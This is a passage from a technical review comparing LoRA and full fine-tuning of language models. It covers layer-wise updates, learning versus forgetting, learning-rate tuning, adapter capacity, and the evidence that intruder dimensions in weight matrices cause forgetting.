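Zhang and colleagues also used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to some of the input tokens, restored the clean activations in one layer, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. Restoring lower layers had the largest effect in the base model, but in models tuned on mathematics or code, the largest effect shifted to higher layers. They infer that fine-tuning stores task knowledge in those higher layers. However, causal tracing shows where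 activations carry information about the answer, and the weight changes that produce those activations could be in earlier layers.

L2-LoRA penalises large updates in the lower layers and leaves the higher ones freer to change. After training on common-sense questions, Llama 7B scored 65.6 percent on ARC-Challenge with this method and 61.3 percent with ordinary LoRA. Its MMLU score fell from 29.8 percent to 28.3 with L2-LoRA and to 23.1 with ordinary LoRA. So the lower layers didn't need large updates for this task. But any penalty makes the total update smaller, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of where the weights change from the effect of how much they change.

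These results conflict with the poor scores Zhao and colleagues got from training only the last layers. The studies used different models and tasks and trained different numbers of layers, and "higher layers" can include much of the upper half of a model. Both studies found the lowest layers a poor choice for training, so they disagree mainly about the last layers.

Another argument for the late layers is that the answer can only be decoded there. Zhao and colleagues tried to predict the next token from the activations of each layer in OLMo 2 32B. Accuracy stayed below 5 percent for the first 50 of the model's 64 layers, then rose to more than 60 percent on MMLU text. However, an earlier layer may already have computed the answer in a form the output head can't decode.

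The two positions are compatible if the middle layers do most of the new computation and the late layers turn the result into the right words and format. Late changes would then be necessary for the task but not sufficient. They could also be large in every run, even when the model learned little, which would explain why their size predicts accuracy gains less well than the size of the middle-layer changes does. No experiment here tests this explanation directly, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that the layers with the largest changes hold most of the new ability.

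## How LoRA and full fine-tuning compare on learning and forgetting

LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce updates of very different rank, but most users care about how well the tuned model does its new task and how much of its earlier ability it keeps. In early comparisons, LoRA often learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. Researchers have since found settings in which LoRA learns nearly as much, at least on small and medium-sized datasets. It is harder to tell whether LoRA still forgets less when it learns as much.

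### Scores by rank in Llama-2-7B

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on either programming or mathematics data, through either continued pretraining or instruction tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or of mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers (Magicoder) or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems with solutions (MetaMathQA).

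They measured learning by the score on HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics, and forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests, where a lower average means more forgetting. Each cell below gives the HumanEval or GSM8K score and then the three-test average, both in percent. The results are for 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining and four passes (epochs) over the instruction-tuning data.

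| Method | Code, continued pretraining | Mathematics, continued pretraining | Code, instructions | Mathematics, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2 / 63.5 | 15.8 / 63.7 | 35.8 / 65.2 | 58.0 / 61.6 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6 / 62.6 | 16.3 / 62.7 | 41.7 / 63.2 | 62.4 / 60.8 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4 / 61.7 | 20.2 / 61.6 | 49.8 / 63.1 | 62.5 / 59.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.3 / 54.5 | 29.3 / 61.8 | 47.0 / 51.2 | 64.2 / 59.0 |

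In continued pretraining, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning at every rank. In instruction tuning, rank 256 was enough to match full fine-tuning on code, and rank 64 came close on mathematics. LoRA mostly learned more and forgot more at higher ranks. Full fine-tuning forgot much more than LoRA when trained on code, but about as much as LoRA at rank 256 when trained on mathematics.

### Forgetting at equal learning

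A model that has learned less will usually have forgotten less too, so the general scores above don't yet show an advantage for LoRA. A fairer comparison takes checkpoints with similar target scores, even if one model trained longer than the other. These pairs come from the same experiments:

| Data | LoRA, rank 256: target / general | Full fine-tuning: target / general |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4 / 61.7 (20 billion tokens) | 21.8 / 59.9 (4 billion tokens) |
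| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3 / 62.0 (16 billion tokens) | 22.4 / 62.9 (4 billion tokens) |
| Code, instructions | 49.8 / 63.1 (4 epochs) | 49.7 / 44.6 (8 epochs) |
| Mathematics, instructions | 62.5 / 59.9 (4 epochs) | 64.1 / 59.9 (2 epochs) |

In continued pretraining on code, LoRA's general score was 7.2 points higher than full fine-tuning's after 20 billion tokens, but only 1.8 points higher when both had learned the same amount, so about three quarters of LoRA's apparent advantage came from learning less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning learned slightly more while forgetting the same amount or less. Biderman and colleagues also conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

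Only in instruction tuning on code does LoRA forget much less than full fine-tuning at equal learning, with a difference of 18.5 points. The two models may not have learned exactly the same amount. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the standard error of each score could be as high as 4 points, and full fine-tuning did better than LoRA at rank 256 when the models sampled more varied answers. But any difference in learning is too small to explain such a large difference in forgetting. Training time also matters, since LoRA's general score fell from 63.1 to 55.2 between the fourth and eighth epochs.

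On this dataset, LoRA reduced forgetting more than either of two ordinary ways of restraining full fine-tuning, weight decay and attention dropout. Attention dropout randomly ignores some attention connections during training. Models trained with LoRA also kept more of the base model's variety when writing several solutions to the same problem.

On a broader mixture of data, LoRA's advantage depended on when training stopped. Biderman and colleagues trained the same model on Tülu-v2-mix, about 326,000 examples of conversation, mathematics, code and other tasks. After two epochs, full fine-tuning had a general score of 66.0, compared with 64.9 to 65.3 for LoRA. After six epochs, full fine-tuning had fallen to 62.1, while LoRA's scores ranged from 62.9 at rank 256 to 65.7 at rank 16. Full fine-tuning performed best after two epochs, so a user who stopped there would have seen no more forgetting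 than with LoRA.

### Conditions for matching full fine-tuning

In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* described the conditions under which LoRA should learn as well as full fine-tuning. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate for each setup. For supervised training, it used the instruction dataset Tulu3 and part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. It measured loss rather than benchmark scores and did not measure forgetting.

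High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then learned more slowly, and the lowest ranks slowed earliest. According to Thinking Machines, an adapter slows down once the data contain more information than its trained parameters can hold.

The adapters also have to cover the right matrices. On Llama 3.1 8B, rank-256 adapters on attention alone did worse than rank-128 adapters on the MLP alone, although each set had about 250 million trained parameters. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters did not improve results further. Thinking Machines found the same pattern in a mixture-of-experts model and in reinforcement learning. Biderman and colleagues had found something similar on Magicoder, where most of the gain came from the MLP. The original LoRA experiments froze the MLP, so they had no adapters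 in the most useful place.

One possible reason is that the MLP holds most of the weights. Early in fine-tuning, how much training on one token changes the prediction of another depends roughly on the dot product of their gradients. That product is a sum over all trained weights, so the largest matrices usually contribute most. LoRA can imitate the early steps of full fine-tuning only if its adapters cover those matrices.

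The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning also depends on batch size, the number of examples in each training step. In training on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind as the batch size grew, and a higher rank did not help. Thinking Machines suspects that the product BA is harder to optimise than a full matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the problem may matter little in practice.

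LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning did. A fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8, and early evidence suggested about 15 for very short runs. The ratio may be higher in short runs because the matrix B starts at zero. Until B has grown, changes to A hardly affect the model, so LoRA learns slowly at first. Thinking Machines has no full explanation for why the ratio is about ten.

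### The capacity argument in numbers

Earlier work on invented facts found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight. A language model's loss on typical training text is about 1 bit per token, so memorising that text takes at most about that much information. By this argument, an adapter should have room for roughly two tokens per trained weight.

For Llama-2-7B with adapters on all seven modules, each unit of rank adds about 2.5 million trained numbers. The ranks that Biderman and colleagues used then have these capacities:

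| Rank | Trained numbers, millions | Capacity, millions of bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | 80 |
| 64 | 160 | 320 |
| 256 | 640 | 1,280 |

Twenty billion tokens is about sixteen times the capacity of rank-256 LoRA, so LoRA should fall behind full fine-tuning in continued pretraining, and it did. The timing is also consistent with a capacity limit. In mathematics, rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning at 2 billion tokens, but was 3 points behind at 4 billion and 9 points behind at 20 billion.

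The estimate works less well for instruction tuning. Magicoder's 73 million tokens should fit easily into a rank-64 adapter, yet rank 64 scored 8 points lower than rank 256 on HumanEval after four epochs, so something besides storage must have limited the smaller adapter. Thinking Machines also warns that memorising a dataset takes more capacity than learning its general patterns, and that nobody yet knows how to measure the capacity that learning those patterns takes.

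Baseten (2025), a company that sells model hosting and training, found a similar limit when it trained a model to write clinical notes. At 30,000 examples, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning with ranks 1 and 4, but not with rank 8 and above.

Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity because its rewards carry little information. In one experiment, Thinking Machines used about 10,000 problems from the MATH benchmark with 32 answers to each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per answer. Even a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B can store that much, since it has 3 million trained parameters. As expected, rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on MATH and GSM8K, within noise. Qwen3-8B-Base also learned almost identically with LoRA and full fine-tuning on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset.

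These results agree with the 13-number experiments on GSM8K, but they are better evidence for low rank in general because they include a Llama model. Thinking Machines chose Llama to avoid the influence of Qwen's pretraining data.

### Comparisons with separately tuned learning rates

If LoRA's best learning rate is ten times that of full fine-tuning, comparing the two at the same rate puts LoRA at a disadvantage. Even a rate chosen for LoRA can be badly wrong. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that changing only the learning rate raised LoRA's average GLUE score from 55.2 to 79.7. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), ten versions of LoRA reached similar peak scores once each had a suitable rate, so some of the improvements claimed for newer versions may come from poor tuning of the original.

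*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) measures how the choice of learning rate affects a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The task was to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 random seeds per method. The preset learning rate for LoRA was already ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, but both were four times too high. This lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so tuning both rates shifted the comparison by about 3 points in LoRA's favour.

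The broadest comparison of this kind is *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026). The three researchers, at Baseten, fine-tuned nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four customer datasets. Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples, and LoRA had rank 64 in all layers. They searched for the best learning rate separately for each method, model, dataset and batch size.

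Full fine-tuning reached a validation loss at least as low as LoRA's in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement over the untuned model. At fixed recommended settings, the average gap in loss between the two methods shrank from 0.008 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. Raising LoRA's rank from 64 to 128 lowered the loss by less than 0.001 nats at best.

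The best learning rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every model size, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found a ratio of ten. The runs here were short, which favours a higher ratio, and the figure of 33 is approximate because the tested rates were about a factor of three apart.

With this tuning, LoRA also lost its advantage of forgetting less. O'Neill and colleagues measured forgetting with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit. They trained models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights for one to eight epochs. At the same number of epochs, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the customer tasks, and IFEval scores fell by similar amounts under both methods.

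When the learning rate is tuned separately for each method, the gap between them on small supervised datasets is thus only about 2 percent of the improvement in loss. It is less clear how much separate tuning would have helped in the experiments by Biderman and colleagues. They did tune both methods, and in their instruction-tuning sweeps LoRA's best learning rate was at least ten times full fine-tuning's. But for continued pretraining on code, they list the same rate, 0.00001, for both.

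LoRA may therefore have learned too slowly on the code data, which would exaggerate how much less it learns and forgets than full fine-tuning. In mathematics, LoRA used four times the learning rate of full fine-tuning and still scored 9 points lower, so the learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference. None of the 2026 comparisons repeats the test with billions of tokens.

### Small updates in the early layers

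Long reasoning may be an exception to LoRA's good results on small datasets. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *NormTune*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on S1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 problems with long worked solutions. They tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and GPQA, and report these average scores:

| Rank | Ordinary LoRA, % | LoRA with NormTune, % |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.4 | 61.6 |
| 64 | 52.3 | 65.6 |
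| 128 | 53.9 | 66.4 |
| 256 | 55.2 | 68.6 |
| 512 | 61.0 | 65.2 |

Full fine-tuning scores 66.4 percent on the same tests. Limited capacity doesn't explain why ordinary LoRA scores so much lower. Even if every example were 32,000 tokens long, the dataset would have 32 million tokens, fewer than the roughly 67 million parameters trained in a rank-8 adapter on this model.

Li and colleagues think the cause is the size of the updates. For each layer, they added up the absolute changes to all weights in the seven modules. Adapters of rank 256 changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning, especially in the early layers. At rank 8, Li and colleagues found no such shortfall in the early layers on common-sense questions or on summaries of government reports. LoRA also scored almost as well as full fine-tuning on the common-sense questions (90.7 percent against 91.2).

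They attribute the weak early updates to conflicting gradients from two groups of tokens. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which mark turns in the reasoning, had high loss at first, and in the early layers their gradients partly cancelled those of the remaining tokens.

Their method, NormTune, trains normally for 30 steps, measures how far each layer has moved, and divides the layers into 16 groups. Each group then gets the learning rate

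η = η_min + (η_max − η_min)(1 − q²)

where q is 0 for the group that moved least and 1 for the group that moved most. The layers that moved least therefore get the highest rate. Raising the rate equally in all layers made LoRA worse, while simply giving the first 45 layers a higher rate raised the rank-256 score from 55.2 to 63.2. This supports the idea that the location of the change matters, although 45 layers are about 70 percent of the model and include most of the middle.

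The size of the gap is uncertain because the full fine-tuning score comes from the paper that introduced the dataset, which used its own evaluation procedure, and because a single problem on an AIME test is worth at least 3.3 points. It is also puzzling that LoRA did best at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same as full fine-tuning, since Thinking Machines and O'Neill and colleagues found that much higher rates worked best. Whatever the reason, using the same rate should make LoRA's updates smaller than those of full fine-tuning.

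Thinking Machines found no such gap on reasoning data, but it measured loss, while Li and colleagues scored final answers. A small difference in loss per token could matter more in a solution of several thousand tokens than in a short one. Reporting both measures for the same models could test this.

### Full-rank updates from a few weights

*LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports a high-rank update that does not cause more forgetting than low-rank updates, which is evidence against the idea that low rank protects a model's earlier abilities. Its method, LIFT, trains only the principal weights, defined here as the 5 percent of entries that are largest when a matrix is rebuilt from its strongest singular directions. LIFT updates this selection during training.

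LIFT did better on average than both LoRA and full fine-tuning:

| Model and tests | Full fine-tuning, % | LoRA, % | LIFT, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, common sense | 83.5 | 81.3 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, common sense | 86.6 | 83.5 | 87.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, arithmetic | 72.8 | 72.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, arithmetic | 80.2 | 79.4 | 81.8 |

The updates were larger than those of the other two methods, and their rank was close to that of full fine-tuning. Yet in the best case, the models kept 20 percent more of their earlier abilities. This suggests that an update doesn't need to be small or low-rank to preserve earlier abilities, and which weights change may matter more.

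LIFT's choice of weights is surprising because the model depends heavily on them. When Liu and colleagues added a little random noise to the principal weights, the model's arithmetic scores fell towards zero, while the same noise in other selections of weights had little effect. Training evidently changes the principal weights in a much less harmful way. The result also contrasts with the reinforcement learning experiments, where training the non-principal half of the weights worked slightly better. LIFT used supervised training, so the best weights to train may depend on the training method.

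### What equal scores can establish

If LoRA and full fine-tuning reach the same score on a target task, LoRA has enough capacity for that task. The models may still differ in how well they have kept earlier abilities, and LoRA's low rank is not necessarily the cause. O'Neill and colleagues found such differences between models that were all fully fine-tuned. They trained Qwen3-8B with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and with Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. The models did equally well on the customer tasks, but those trained with Muon scored 9 points higher on IFEval on average.

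The learning-rate schedule can have a similar effect. In a single test over eight epochs, a constant learning rate gave almost the same validation loss as a decreasing one (0.13 compared with 0.14), but the model trained at the constant rate scored only 15 percent on IFEval, compared with 39 percent for the other. A comparison therefore shows that LoRA itself causes a difference in forgetting only if it matches the target score and rules out effects of the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule.

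Equal scores are also weak evidence of how the weights changed, since updates of very different rank can solve the same task. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore examined the weight matrices for differences that do not appear in the target scores.

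## Intruder dimensions and the evidence that they cause forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues compared models trained to nearly the same accuracy with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning left the strongest singular vectors of each weight matrix almost the same as in the pretrained model. After LoRA, some of the strongest vectors resembled none of the pretrained ones, and the researchers named these new vectors intruder dimensions.

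In the first version of their paper, from 2024, Shuttleworth and colleagues linked intruder dimensions to forgetting and conjectured that the dimensions were harmful. They later found that weakening these dimensions in a finished model restored some of its earlier ability, and concluded in the NeurIPS 2025 version that intruder dimensions cause forgetting.

### How to count intruder dimensions

The test applies to the whole tuned matrix W_tuned, not to the update alone. A singular vector y of W_tuned is an intruder dimension if

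maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix W, and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The sign of the cosine has no meaning here, because reversing a read direction together with its write direction leaves the matrix unchanged. The count for a whole model takes five steps:

1. Calculate the singular value decomposition of each pretrained matrix and of its tuned version.
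2. Take the k strongest write directions of the tuned matrix.
3. For each one, find its largest cosine with any write direction of the pretrained matrix.
4. If that cosine is below ε, count the direction as an intruder.
5. Add up the counts for all matrices.

The main results use k = 10 and a range of values for ε. RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the two main models, has 72 matrices in its 12 layers, so its count of intruder dimensions can reach 720. LLaMA-2-7B has 224 matrices, so its maximum is 2,240.

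An intruder also moves every vector ranked below it down one place. If it enters second, the old second vector becomes third. In a grid of cosines between old and new vectors, the line of high values then shifts off the diagonal. Shuttleworth and colleagues found this shift after LoRA, but after full fine-tuning the high values stayed on the diagonal.

An intruder can lie within the space that the pretrained matrix can write to. The write directions of a full-rank square matrix span the entire output space, so the squared cosines of y with them add up to 1. But y can have a low cosine with each direction if it spreads over many of them. In the 768 dimensions of RoBERTa-base, the largest cosine can be as low as 1/√768, or about 0.036. For a random vector, the largest cosine is typically about 0.12 in RoBERTa-base and about 0.06 in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2-7B.

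A threshold of 0.5 can therefore count a direction as an intruder even if it contains only old directions. For example, an equal mixture of five pretrained directions has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with each of them. Even a small update can produce such a mixture when the singular values involved are nearly equal. The ten strongest singular values are usually farther apart, which is a good reason to keep k small. Fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruders among their top ten directions, even at thresholds from about 0.6 to 0.9. At ε = 0.9, an equal mixture of just two old directions would count as an intruder, since its largest cosine is 0.71.

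The procedure compares only write directions. If an adapter made a matrix respond to a new kind of input but sent the result along an existing write direction, the procedure would not count that change.

Other researchers have adopted the idea with different definitions, so their counts are not directly comparable. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) uses the same threshold but applies it to every singular vector of the tuned matrix, including the weakest. In *VeFA*, Wang, Gu and Huang (2025) object to comparing single vectors at all, because reordering a layer's hidden units, with matching changes in the next layer, changes the cosines but not the model's output. They propose measuring how much of a tuned vector lies in the subspace of the strongest pretrained write directions.

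Their definition doesn't solve the problem, because reordering the units reorders the entries of every write direction, which moves the subspace too. The problem is unlikely to matter much in practice, since fine-tuning starts at the pretrained weights and nothing in it favors swapping units. A more practical concern is that the number of intruders and their energy do not always rise together, as Wang and colleagues found in a larger RoBERTa model. A barely dominant intruder adds as much to the count as a very strong one.

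### Where intruder dimensions appear

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small text-classification model from 2019, on six tasks: entailment (MNLI), duplicate questions (QQP), sentiment (SST-2), fact verification (FEVER), and two tests of common sense (SIQA and WinoGrande). The LoRA ranks ran from 1 to 768. They also examined the programming and mathematics versions of LLaMA-2-7B that Biderman and colleagues had released, and four versions of the older LLaMA-7B tuned on the Alpaca instructions.

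In RoBERTa-base, intruders appeared consistently at ranks up to 16, even with low thresholds, and were rare or absent at rank 64. In LLaMA-2-7B, they appeared at ranks up to at least 256. A rank-2,048 adapter had none, and its curve across thresholds closely resembled full fine-tuning's. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at this rank trains 16.8 million numbers, exactly as many as the matrix contains. The paper describes this adapter as a mathematics model, but it lists a rank-2,048 checkpoint only for code.

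The difference between the methods is less clear outside the top ten directions. With ε = 0.5, LoRA generally had more intruders than full fine-tuning, however many directions the researchers included. But on some RoBERTa tasks, full fine-tuning had more than rank-1 LoRA once the count included the weakest fifth of the directions. Mixing among directions with nearly equal singular values would produce this result.

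Magicoder, a dataset of programming instructions, was a more serious exception. Full fine-tuning and LoRA produced similar numbers of intruder dimensions throughout the spectrum when LLaMA-2-7B was trained on it. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between code and ordinary text. Yet Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on this dataset caused far more forgetting than LoRA. So the number of intruder dimensions across the whole spectrum does not explain why one method forgets more than the other.

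LoRA doesn't produce intruders in every model. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) applied the test with k = 10 and ε = 0.5 to rank-256 adapters for newer models. The share of adapted matrices with an intruder was 0 percent in OLMo-2-7B, 8 to 17 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 91 percent in Mistral-7B. They attribute the differences to the strength of each update relative to the pretrained spectrum.

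### Training settings that create more intruders

Intruders develop gradually. Shuttleworth and colleagues followed one matrix through training and saw an intruder move up the ranking as its singular value grew, while its direction kept changing. The random seed hardly affected the number of intruders across five runs on MNLI. At rank 8, training on larger parts of MNLI produced more intruders, up to a plateau, whereas at rank 1 the number was about the same for any amount of data.

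The 2024 version illustrates how an intruder could arise by adding λvvᵀ to a pretrained matrix, where v is a random direction and λ is larger than the matrix's largest singular value. In a high-dimensional space, v will be almost at right angles to every existing singular vector, and λ is large enough to make v rank first among the matrix's singular vectors. If an update with the same energy were spread over hundreds of directions, no single term would be large enough to do this.

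The scaling constant α also had a large effect. The main RoBERTa experiments set α = 2r, as Biderman and colleagues did. In a second series, with α fixed at 8, intruders appeared at every rank, even 768, and the updates were concentrated in fewer directions. At rank 768 on MNLI, the entropy effective rank of the updates was below 50 with α = 8 and above 100 with α = 2r, compared with more than 400 for full fine-tuning.

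The result of this comparison may depend as much on the learning rate as on α. According to the 2024 version, the researchers held the product of α and the learning rate at 0.0024 as they varied the rank. With α = 2r, that gives a learning rate of 0.0012 at rank 1 and only 0.0000016 at rank 768. If the same rule held in the second series, its learning rate was 0.0003 at every rank, or 192 times as high at rank 768. Intruder dimensions could therefore have declined at higher ranks in the main RoBERTa experiments partly because the learning rate fell. The 2025 version lists both the learning rate and α as contributors to intruder dimensions.

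Another experiment suggests how the learning rate could have this effect. Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A at random values, with all singular values equal to 1, and trained only B. The number of high-ranking intruders dropped sharply. They think multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates differences in strength between directions. For example, if A and B each have one direction three times as strong as the rest, and the two directions line up, that direction is nine times as strong as the rest in BA. At a very low learning rate, A stays closer to its random start, so ordinary LoRA becomes more like training B alone. However, freezing A may also have made the update weaker, which would reduce intruders by itself.

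Four variants of LoRA also produced intruder dimensions on MNLI. AdaLoRA distributes the rank unevenly among modules, LoRA+ gives A and B different learning rates, and VeRA trains only scale factors for fixed random matrices. The fourth, PiSSA, whose adapter starts from the strongest pretrained directions, produced many intruders. As with ordinary LoRA, the variants tended to have very few at rank 64.

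### Forgetting at equal accuracy

The RoBERTa models reached similar accuracy with both methods, which makes their forgetting easier to compare:

| Task | Full fine-tuning, % | LoRA with α = 2r, range over seven ranks, % |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.2 | 86.2–87.1 |
| QQP | 91.5 | 90.2–90.9 |
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 93.8–95.0 |
| SIQA | 65.5 | 62.7–66.8 |
| WinoGrande | 62.5 | 61.3–64.4 |
| FEVER | 66.9 | 66.6–67.9 |

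Only on QQP was full fine-tuning better than LoRA at every rank, by about half a point to a little over one point.

RoBERTa learned in pretraining to fill in hidden words, not to predict the next one, so the usual next-word loss does not apply. Shuttleworth and colleagues instead hid each token in turn and calculated the model's loss on it, a measure called pseudo-loss. They used samples of news, web pages, stories and books from RoBERTa's pretraining data.

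The two versions of the paper report different results. In the 2024 version, forgetting followed a U-shaped curve across ranks, with the least forgetting at rank 64. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at ranks 8 and 64 but more at ranks 1 and 768. Intruders could explain the result at rank 1 but not at rank 768, where the researchers suspected overfitting. The 2025 version reports that full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA on every task, but that some choices of α and learning rate reverse this order, even when accuracy is nearly identical. The models that forgot least had the fewest intruders.

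The 2025 version also concludes that LoRA's advantage is inherent to the method and does not come from learning less. The only evidence for this that compares LoRA and full fine-tuning at matched target scores is from RoBERTa-base. For LLaMA-2-7B, the two methods' target scores often differ widely.

Full fine-tuning thus usually causes more forgetting than LoRA, although it produces almost no intruders among the model's strongest directions. Intruders therefore can't be necessary for forgetting. They also can't explain the difference between the two methods, because LoRA would then cause more forgetting. At most, they explain why some LoRA models forget more than others.

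### Correlation with forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this narrower claim by comparing the number of intruders with the amount of forgetting across models. They used the Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order and is 1 when ranking the models by intruders gives the same order as ranking them by forgetting. The correlation was a nearly perfect 0.971 for RoBERTa-base and a moderate 0.59 for LLaMA-2-7B.

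The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with test accuracy. The researchers see this as a sign that intruders affect what a model forgets but not how well it learns. But the evidence is weak for RoBERTa-base, because the models had been trained to similar accuracy, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

The number of intruder dimensions could correlate closely with forgetting even if the intruders did no particular harm. A higher learning rate or more training data makes the update larger, and a larger update can both push new directions to the top of the spectrum and damage earlier abilities.

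### Training on six tasks in sequence

If intruders are harmful, they should do more damage as they accumulate. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by training RoBERTa-base on six tasks one after another: MNLI, QQP, SST-2, SIQA, WinoGrande and FEVER. After each task they merged the adapter into the weights and started the next task with a new one. They then tested the model on all six tasks. For each test they trained a new classification head, the small output layer that turns the model's final vectors into a choice of answer, and kept the rest of the model fixed.

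LoRA and full fine-tuning did about equally well on each task right after learning it. As training continued, low-rank LoRA lost more accuracy on earlier tasks than full fine-tuning did. At rank 1, accuracy on each of the first three tasks eventually fell below that of the original pretrained model with a trained head. Later training had therefore made the model's internal vectors less useful for those three tasks than they were before any fine-tuning. Higher ranks behaved more like full fine-tuning, and in the 2024 version they retained more accuracy on MNLI at the end than full fine-tuning did.

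LoRA models accumulated intruder dimensions from task to task, while full fine-tuning largely preserved the pretrained singular vectors. With α fixed at 8, LoRA models of every rank had intruder dimensions and fell below the pretrained baseline on the first two tasks, so high rank alone evidently does not protect a model in sequential training.

The results don't isolate the effect of intruders, because the low-rank models also had much higher learning rates if the recipe in the 2024 version applied throughout. Under that recipe, the rate at rank 1 was 64 times the rate at rank 64. The experiment also covers only one small model and one order of tasks, and retraining the heads could hide some forgetting that a user would notice. LoRA users can also avoid merging by keeping a separate adapter for each task, which leaves the pretrained weights untouched, so changes from successive tasks don't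 accumulate.

### Weakening intruders in a finished model

The best evidence for a causal role comes from editing models after training. Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder in each matrix, with write direction u, singular value σ and read direction v, and changed only its strength:

W_new = W + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 leaves the tuned matrix unchanged, λ = 0 removes the intruder dimension, and λ = 2 doubles it. Only the strongest intruder in each matrix is scaled, and matrices without an intruder don't change, so setting λ = 0 doesn't restore the pretrained model.

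The experiment scaled the intruder dimensions by seven values of λ between 0 and 2 in six RoBERTa models fine-tuned with LoRA, at two ranks for each of MNLI, QQP and FEVER. Weakening the intruders clearly reduced forgetting, measured as pseudo-loss on pretraining text, and barely affected test accuracy. Strengthening them by half left accuracy nearly unchanged but made forgetting much worse.

LLaMA-2-7B gave similar results in many cases. In one, setting λ to 0.3 cut forgetting by 33.3 percent and accuracy by only 0.1 percent. But for the rank-16 adapter trained on MetaMathQA, the same λ cut forgetting by 46.5 percent and accuracy by 15.0 percent. In that adapter, the intruder dimensions held a substantial part of what the model had learned, perhaps because an adapter with so few directions has few others to store it in.

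As a control, the researchers changed a neighbouring singular vector of similar strength that came from pretraining, in the same RoBERTa matrices. Weakening this vector sharply increased forgetting and lowered accuracy more than weakening the intruder did. Strengthening it was also harmful. The benefit of weakening intruders is therefore not an effect of weakening any strong direction.

The control leaves out another possibility, which is that forgetting depends simply on how far the weights have moved from their pretrained values. Let g = uᵀΔWv be the part of the singular value σ that comes from the update. The squared distance between the edited matrix and the pretrained one is then

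‖ΔW‖² − 2(1 − λ)σg + (1 − λ)²σ²

Suppose the update has a norm of 12, and the intruder has a strength of 10, of which 9 comes from the update and 1 from the pretrained matrix. The neighbouring pretrained vector also has a strength of 10, and the update contributes nothing to it. The four kinds of edit have these effects:

| Edit | Distance from the pretrained matrix (12.0 before the edit) | Forgetting in the RoBERTa experiments |
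|---|---|---|
| Intruder weakened, λ = 0.5 | 8.9 | fell |
| Intruder strengthened, λ = 1.5 | 16.1 | rose |
| Pretrained vector weakened, λ = 0.5 | 13.0 | rose |
| Pretrained vector strengthened, λ = 1.5 | 13.0 | rose |

Forgetting fell in the only case where the edit moved the matrix closer to its pretrained state. Distance from that state would be enough to predict all four results, even if intruder dimensions had no special role.

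The problem is greatest at rank 1, where the update to each matrix has a single direction and an intruder consists mostly of that direction. Setting λ to 0.3 is then nearly the same as multiplying the whole update to that matrix by 0.3. The model can stay accurate if the update was stronger than the task required. This was the case in Altaf's experiments on Qwen3-0.6B, where shrinking every update by about a quarter raised the GSM8K score.

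At higher ranks, the edit is a more specific test because it leaves the rest of the update in place. It shows that part of the update did harm and was often unnecessary for the new task. To show that this part did harm because it was an intruder, researchers would have to remove an equal amount of the update from other directions and find a smaller benefit. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared intruders only with pretrained vectors, but Xie and Alanwar have since run interventions that match the size of the change.

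## How strong an update must be to create an intruder dimension

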